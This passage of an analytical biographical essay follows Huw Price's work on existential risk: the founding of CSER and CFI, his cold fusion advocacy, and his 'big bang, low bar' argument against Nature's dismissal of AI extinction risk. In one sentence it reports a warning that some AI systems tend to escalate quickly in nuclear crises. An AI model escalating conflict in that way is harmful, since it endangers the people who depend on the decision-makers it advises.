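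Even if all three replies succeed, they show only that machines might one day outdo us. Price still had to explain why anyone should act on that now. He appealed to the stakes, asking whether readers would bet their grandchildren's lives on the optimistic view. He also borrowed Tallinn's comparison with wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even if accidents are rare and a belt occasionally makes things worse.

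The philosopher Nicholas Agar later resisted a similar step in the work of Nick Bostrom, the director of FHI. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) accepted that AI presents problems nobody can currently solve, but separated those we can rationally expect to solve from those we can't. That is a reasonable answer to a proposal to delay AI, but it has less force against Price, who in 2013 was asking only for research, which is part of what would make it rational to expect a solution. Still, the seat belt comparison also makes Price's case look stronger than it was, because engineers know from a great many crashes what a belt does, while nobody had comparable evidence about what a research centre would do.

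### Paying for the research

The founders announced CSER before it had premises or long-term funding. A donation from Tallinn paid for its first lectures and workshops and for staff time spent applying for grants. In January 2013 Price, Rees, Bostrom and the economist Partha Dasgupta asked the European Research Council to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The bid passed two rounds, but CSER later reported that it had failed in the last one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the founders had brought in to build up the centre, told Hebden that people wrongly assumed a university just gives money to a centre with famous names attached. In the spring of 2015 CSER was still mainly a network of people, with three postdoctoral researchers due to start by the summer.

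A grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation then funded a larger programme, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, which Price led from October 2015 to September 2018. It was meant to produce practical advice as well as papers. One of its five parts dealt with the culture of science, particularly the consequences of dismissing a warning that turns out to be correct. Price later wrote a good deal about this subject.

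Cambridge described the effects of this work in *Existential Risk*, its submission to the 2021 national assessment of British university research. CSER and FHI had organised the workshop behind *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which encouraged AI researchers to consider the risks before publishing their results. Early in 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing some of its work, and Cambridge attributed the delay to the report. Universities write these submissions to show their own influence, and OpenAI may have had other reasons. There is better evidence that CSER helped create a parliamentary group on future generations. CSER researchers proposed the group in a paper, set it up with MPs and peers, and ran its secretariat for the first year.

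### A second centre, for AI alone

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, awarded Cambridge £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). Price was to direct it, with the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. The centre had partner groups at Oxford under Bostrom, at Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan and at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell.

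CSER's staff had helped develop the proposal, but the new centre was independent and had a different remit. CSER studies catastrophic risks from any source, and its work on AI concentrated on catastrophe and superintelligence. CFI studies only AI, but it covers both benefits and dangers, in the near and distant future. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) gave autonomous weapons as an example of a nearer-term problem that CFI would work on.

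CFI opened in October 2016. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, written for other philosophers of science, Price described its ten early projects, most of them shared between institutions. Some were technical, such as aligning AI reliably with human values and making a learning system's decisions fair and understandable. Others were in the social sciences and humanities, such as one on AI and democracy and one on the stories people tell about intelligent machines. He called the projects the "root structure" of a new research community because each was also meant to draw in people from its own field.

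That autumn he published *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene* in the online magazine *Aeon*. "Machinocene" is his name for an era in which machines, more than people, shape the planet. He had spent much of his 2013 essay defending the idea that machines might match human intelligence, but now he reported that most AI specialists thought this more likely than not within the century. He added that AI had become useful enough to attract huge investment, which would keep it advancing.

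The new essay was mostly about what future humanity should aim for. Price borrowed another comparison from Tallinn, in which humanity sets off into space in a fleet of giant ships. The passengers would want safe ships, with food and housing for everyone on board, but they would also need to choose a destination. Price thought AI research was concentrating on safety and short-term effects, and that people knew very little about which long-term futures would be good or how to steer towards them. He also thought humanity would have to get this right the first time.

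According to the University of Bonn's page *Prof. Dr. Huw Price*, Price was academic director of CSER from 2012 to 2018 and of CFI from 2016 to 2021, so for about two years he held both posts as well as his chair.

### Whose future?

Price wrote in his "Machinocene" essay that humans have "an obvious common interest" in getting AI right. Two researchers at institutes he had worked with, Luke Kemp at CSER and Carla Zoe Cremer at FHI, soon questioned this way of thinking about the future. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) criticised the methods of the whole field.

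Cremer and Kemp mainly criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they traced to Bostrom's early papers. It combines the hope that technology will produce happier and more capable successors to human beings, the moral view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, and the claim that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now. Bostrom defined an existential risk as a threat either to the survival of intelligent life from Earth or to its potential for desirable development. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that this definition would class a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They doubted that many people would agree.

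They also thought such definitions too vague to use, because they leave unclear how much potential must be lost, how permanently, and how likely the loss must be. Two researchers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same risk because they have different values, and readers may not notice. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are desirable, and to involve the public in deciding which risks are worth taking.

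Not all of this applies to Price. The CSER founders' definition was about dangers to the human species, which is close to what Cremer and Kemp recommended studying. His 2013 essay appealed to concern for grandchildren and didn't depend on vast numbers of future people. But Cremer and Kemp also objected that the field was elitist, because it was concentrated in a few elite universities and relied on very rich donors, and they named Tallinn's role at CSER as an example. This criticism does apply to Price, who had planned to lend a neglected subject Cambridge's prestige. That may have been the quickest way to draw attention to the subject, but it also gave a small and unrepresentative group a large say in which dangers people took seriously.

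The philosopher Toby Ord had already offered one answer in his book *The Precipice* (2020), proposing that humanity should first make itself safe and then take its time to discuss what kind of future it wants. Cremer and Kemp replied that people can't identify every threat to their potential before deciding what that potential is. They accepted that extinction is different, because almost everyone wants to avoid it. Their objection therefore doesn't undermine much of CSER's work. It applies more to the question in Price's fleet comparison, where the passengers have to choose a destination and may not all want the same one. *An Anthology of Global Risk* reprinted Cremer and Kemp's essay in 2024.

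### The two centres in 2026

Both centres now belong to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in November 2023 and also includes the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. CFI opened ten years ago, and its original grant was for ten years. The institute still listed CFI as one of its three centres in the summer of 2026, and reported in July that CFI members had taken part in an EU scientific panel.

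CSER has had less stable leadership. The Future of Life Institute funded a five-year director's post, which Matthew Connelly took up in July 2023, but by late 2024 he was leaving for Columbia University. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) advertised for a one-year replacement while the centre made the case for a permanent position. S. M. Amadae, an expert on nuclear security, became director in 2025. The centre also teaches a master's course in global risk and resilience, and in 2026 it was hiring an assistant professor to help run the course.

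In 2026, Amadae and colleagues in Cambridge and Helsinki published a free textbook and course on nuclear weapons, which the university announced in *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*. In the announcement, Amadae warned that a new arms race may have begun, and that leaders with about 15 minutes to decide might defer to AI systems, some of which tend to escalate quickly.

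## Writing on neglected risks since 2015, and the emeritus years

In January 2019, Price joined the first board of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies how data and AI affect society. When he retired in 2020, he became an emeritus professor at Cambridge and an emeritus fellow of Trinity. CFI's profile lists him as chair of its strategy group after he stepped down as director. The University of Bonn made him a Distinguished Professor Emeritus in 2022, and his 2024 papers list both Trinity and Bonn as his affiliations.

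Much of Price's writing for general readers since 2015 has been about false negatives, cases where scientists or journalists dismiss a warning or claim that is correct. In 2017 CSER held a Cambridge workshop on the problem. The speakers included researchers from fields with poor reputations, among them AI risk, geoengineering and cold fusion. Price has written most about cold fusion and, since 2023, about AI.

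### The reputation trap

In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop. They had passed a current through heavy water using an electrode made of palladium, a metal that absorbs deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. They reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result, but most failed. Within about a year most scientists regarded cold fusion as discredited, but a small community kept researching it, often under the name "low-energy nuclear reactions" (LENR).

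Price took an interest in cold fusion in late 2011, when a physicist friend joked on Facebook about two improbable claims from Italy. One was that particles called neutrinos had travelled faster than light. The other came from Andrea Rossi, an engineer who said he had a cold fusion reactor that produced useful amounts of heat. The friend thought the neutrino claim was more likely to be true because respectable scientists had done the experiment. Price favoured Rossi's, because atomic nuclei hold a huge amount of energy and he knew of no conclusive argument that it couldn't be released at low temperatures. They bet a dinner on it. The experimenters soon traced the neutrino result to a loose optical lead.

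In a December 2015 essay for *Aeon*, reprinted in his 2022 survey of the subject, Price argued that cold fusion was in a "reputation trap". He wrote that scientists ignore new results because they think the subject is pseudoscience, and they think so because other laboratories failed to reproduce the original results in 1989. Price called this circular. A failure to reproduce a result is always provisional, he argued, so a later success ought to interest people. But anyone who looks at the subject with an open mind risks getting the same bad reputation, and the people already in the trap cannot argue their way out because nobody outside will listen.

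He accepted that reputation usually helps science by acting as quality control, but he objected to its influence on subjects where one kind of error does far more harm than the other. Investigating cold fusion wastes some time and money if it is an illusion, but if it is real, the world has lost a generation of progress towards clean energy by ignoring it. He suggested a large prize for the first reliable replication.

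Much of Price's optimism in the essay came from Rossi. Teams of Swedish and Italian physicists had reported large amounts of excess heat from his device, he had obtained a US patent, and an American investor, Tom Darden, was backing him. Price said this evidence was not conclusive and fraud was still conceivable, but he thought fraud and error looked less and less likely. He expected the field to become mainstream soon.

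The biologist Jerry Coyne objected two days later in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015). He said that scientists had rushed to test the original claim, and that nobody had detected the gamma rays he would expect from fusion. He also thought scientists already had an incentive to look, because the first to confirm cold fusion would win a Nobel Prize. On Rossi's device, he relied on the physicist Ethan Siegel, who had examined the longer of the two tests. Rossi himself had put in the fuel, started and stopped the reactor and taken out the powder, and the supposedly independent testers had all worked on his devices before.

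The Nobel Prize is only a partial answer to Price, since a young physicist would have to risk a career before knowing whether there was anything to find. Siegel's criticisms of the test were more damaging because they undermined Price's main example, though they didn't affect his argument about the consequences of error.

By Price's own account, Rossi's story ended badly. In 2016 an appointed expert reported that Rossi's plant had produced many times the energy it used during a year-long trial. Darden's company did not believe this and withheld an $89 million success fee. Rossi sued, then settled out of court in 2017. That November Price went to Stockholm for a demonstration of a newer device, which did not give him much confidence. In 2019 he conceded that Rossi had not produced convincing evidence and that there were signs of dishonesty in Rossi's dealings with Darden's company, but he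 still thought Rossi might have something.

By then Price had placed his hopes in others. He had bet several critics that Rossi or another inventor, Robert Godes, would produce fairly convincing evidence within three years. He thought Godes had done so, based on an experienced tester's measurement of a few watts of excess heat. In his 2022 survey he gave at least 80% credence to the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company that had published a timeline of increasingly powerful devices. He reasoned that the timeline must be accurate, a sincere mistake or a deception. He considered deception vanishingly unlikely and gave a sincere mistake a probability of less than 20%.

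That looks overconfident. Price had also thought error and fraud increasingly unlikely in Rossi's case, where outside physicists had at least published tests. Clean Planet's timeline came from the company itself. He replied that Clean Planet was only the most visible part of thirty years of research, but a long series of disputed results does not make a company's account of its own progress reliable. In 2021 the Japanese business press expected a prototype boiler in 2022 and sales in 2023. In *Gatekeeping* (2026), Messinger, Metzler and Price were still looking forward to a working prototype from Clean Planet or someone else.

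### Too hasty, or wrong?

Messinger, Metzler and Price call their paper a "partial history" in both senses, incomplete and partisan, because they hope to contribute to cold fusion research themselves. Messinger and Metzler belong to an MIT team with US government funding to study it. All three are nearly certain that scientists and editors were reckless to dismiss the subject, given what was at stake. They think the dismissal very probably meant discarding some interesting new science, and they see a significant but hard-to-estimate chance that the world also lost an important technology.

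They make a good case that the dismissal was hasty. Fleischmann and Pons had published few details of their method, so most of the laboratories that tried to repeat it in 1989 were improvising. The two chemists reported excess heat in only 10–20% of their electrodes, and a celebrated negative experiment at MIT tested just one. Even if the effect were real, a test of one electrode would miss it at least 80% of the time.

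That November an expert panel of the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would be a useful source of energy. It advised against special funding but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments. Messinger and colleagues object that, with so much at stake, the panel should have asked whether there was convincing evidence that cold fusion was not real. David Lindley, an editor at *Nature*, was much harsher. In March 1990 he wondered in the journal whether "unrestrained mockery" would have finished cold fusion off sooner. He named Lord Kelvin on the age of the Sun and Ernest Rutherford on atomic energy as precedents for this kind of confidence, but both had been wrong.

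It is much less clear that the effect exists. Google spent about $10 million on a new investigation involving some 30 researchers, who reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of it. They said they could not rule it out because they had failed to create the conditions in which it was supposed to occur. In a 2004 government review, a third of the eighteen reviewers were at least somewhat convinced by the evidence for nuclear reactions at low energies. But in 2021 ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk research, noted that after more than thirty years the field still had no widely accepted, repeatable experiment and no sound theory.

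ARPA-E then gave about $10 million to eight projects. It encouraged them to look for radiation more than heat, because heat is easy to mismeasure and does not prove a nuclear reaction. Messinger and colleagues say that early reports from the programme are encouraging. They also cite a 2025 paper from an EU project that found signs of a new type of fusion reaction at very low energies, which would be interesting physics but is far from a device that heats a building.

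They also complain that Google's researchers were not replicating anything, since nobody has the full original recipe. This may be true, but the same reply could be used to dismiss any negative result on cold fusion, so a claim defended this way can stay open for decades without becoming any more likely. Norman Ramsey, the physicist who co-chaired the 1989 panel, wrote in a preamble to its report that people could always attribute a failed experiment to unknown causes. He got the preamble included by threatening to resign.

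A reputation trap does not settle the matter either, because it would keep scientists away from a false claim as well as a true one. As the Caltech physicist David Goodstein described in 1994, the trap also meant that outsiders no longer checked cold fusion papers and insiders avoided criticising each other for fear of helping their enemies. This supports Price's view that treating people as outcasts is bad for science, but it is also a reason to be wary of the evidence those people produced. Price has a strong case that scientists closed the subject too quickly and with too much scorn, and a much weaker one that cold fusion is probably real.

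### *Nature* and the end of the world

In June 2023 the *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argued that warnings about human extinction, which it called "fearmongering narratives", distracted people from real problems. It also argued that these warnings suited technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

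In July 2023, Price and Matthew Connelly, CSER's new director, replied in *Nature and the Machines*. They argued that people can worry about present and future dangers at once, and that the two are connected. For example, if addictive apps damage people's mental health, society will be less able to deal with every other threat. Their more serious charge was that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger with the certainty that doing so required. Leading AI researchers had raised the alarm, and although others disagreed, nobody had come close to proving them wrong.

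*Nature* printed a letter from the two that October. That month, Price (2023) also turned the reply into a general argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. His rule is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thought people often forgot this rule because it had no catchy name, unlike "correlation is not causation", so he offered his title as a slogan.

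The reasoning comes from the philosopher of science Heather Douglas, who works on inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, weighed by the harm each error would do. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with chest pain to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Douglas argued that scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for considering what will happen if they are wrong. Just as a driver can be reckless without hitting anyone, Price thought the editors had been reckless, or close to it, whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous.

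### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned that cold weather made a launch too dangerous. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

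NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. It flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles.

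Because an AI catastrophe could kill eight billion people, Price and Connelly suggested a stricter standard based on commercial aviation. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. Price and Connelly proposed this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from AI that could threaten the species.

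Even this limit is generous by the logic of the rule. Eight billion is more than a billion times seven, so if the acceptable risk fell in proportion to the number of lives at stake, NASA's target of 1 in 100,000 would become about 1 in 100 trillion. It is also unclear what the equivalent of a flight is for AI. A risk of 1 in 10 million for each new system allows far more danger than the same risk for all of them together.

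These difficulties matter less than they might seem to, because nobody can show that the risk from AI is below any of these figures. But the figures are limits on how much risk to accept, while Price's rule is about which warnings deserve a hearing. A warning can easily deserve a hearing without justifying a halt to AI development, which would have major drawbacks of its own.

### Too many warnings

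An obvious objection is that the rule would let in every far-fetched warning. In the extreme case, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens enormous harm if you refuse. However little you believe him, he can name a harm big enough to outweigh your doubts. In *Big bang, low bar*, the final version of his argument, Price (2024) proposed relying on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He also replied that the probabilities of disaster in the debate about AI are "very far from tiny".

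He also responded to the complaint that these probabilities are guesses. He argued that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that when people have to make a choice, they must use the best judgements available.

These are good answers for AI. But relying on experts changes the rule, since a warning now needs credible people behind it as well as high stakes, and this makes cold fusion harder to defend. Price could cite eminent AI researchers such as Stuart Russell, but most physicists disagreed with him about cold fusion, and he relied on a minority who had worked on it for years. He could say that this minority are the real experts because the others have not looked at the evidence. But people rarely spend years on a subject they think is worthless, so those who know a discredited field best will mostly be believers, whether or not its claims are true.

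People can also investigate only so many warnings. Price accepted that time and money are short, but he thought this was a reason to study the near and distant risks of AI together, because decisions made now may restrict what people can do later. That is a fair reply to *Nature*'s editors, who had treated the two as competing priorities, but it doesn't help a funding agency faced with fifty unlikely warnings, each cheap to investigate but expensive together. In 2015 Price had asked whether science could avoid harmful reputation traps "without opening the floodgates", and said he wasn't sure.

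In *Calling Attention to Elephants*, Price (2024) ranked his own unpopular causes by how confident he was in them. He was most confident that hereditary monarchy is wrong because it conscripts children into public office, followed by AI risk, retrocausality and cold fusion. By potential impact, he ranked AI first and cold fusion second. For these two, he explained, he was confident that people need to study them, not that AI will cause a disaster or that cold fusion will work.

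In the same essay he accused *Nature* of "reckless blindness" to the consequences of error in both cases. He judged its treatment of cold fusion more severely because that campaign had gone on for months. He also asked whether the house journal of the fossil fuel industry would have behaved any differently. This was an odd question, since he had objected when *Nature*'s editors cast doubt on other people's motives.

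### Reluctance to warn

Price's evidence that people keep quiet to protect their reputations came mostly from his own experience and a few historical cases. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) studied a closely related problem in *Crying wolf*. Across ten studies with 5,342 participants, they found that people are reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they expect blame if nothing happens.

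In one study, about 400 Americans imagined they were experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus and could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their likelihood of warning society at 4.56 on average if the public would know their names and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. In another study, 500 AI researchers were more worried about criticism for warning of an unlikely catastrophe than for warning of a smaller but likelier harm. These fears seem reasonable, since people, even judges and lawyers, made the mistake of thinking a warning less justified when the disaster had not happened.

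So concern for reputation does discourage warnings, most of all about the unlikely disasters that people shouldn't ignore under Price's rule. But the studies don't show that scientists wrongly dismiss the warnings they hear, or that the experts who keep quiet are usually right. Participants mostly imagined what they would do, and the effect of anonymity in the virus study was modest. They also feared being blamed if a disaster didn't happen, which is slightly different from a reputation trap, where people lose respect for taking a subject seriously at all, before anyone knows the answer.

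Price's own remedies include discouraging insults such as "crank" and "pseudoscience" in scientific debate, even if this makes it harder to keep bad science out. Caviola and colleagues found that people were much more willing to warn when others had already done so, which lends some support to CSER's plan to put eminent names behind neglected subjects. They also found that people who said from the start that a disaster was unlikely but worth preparing for received less blame when it didn't happen, and that their listeners knew better how seriously to take them.
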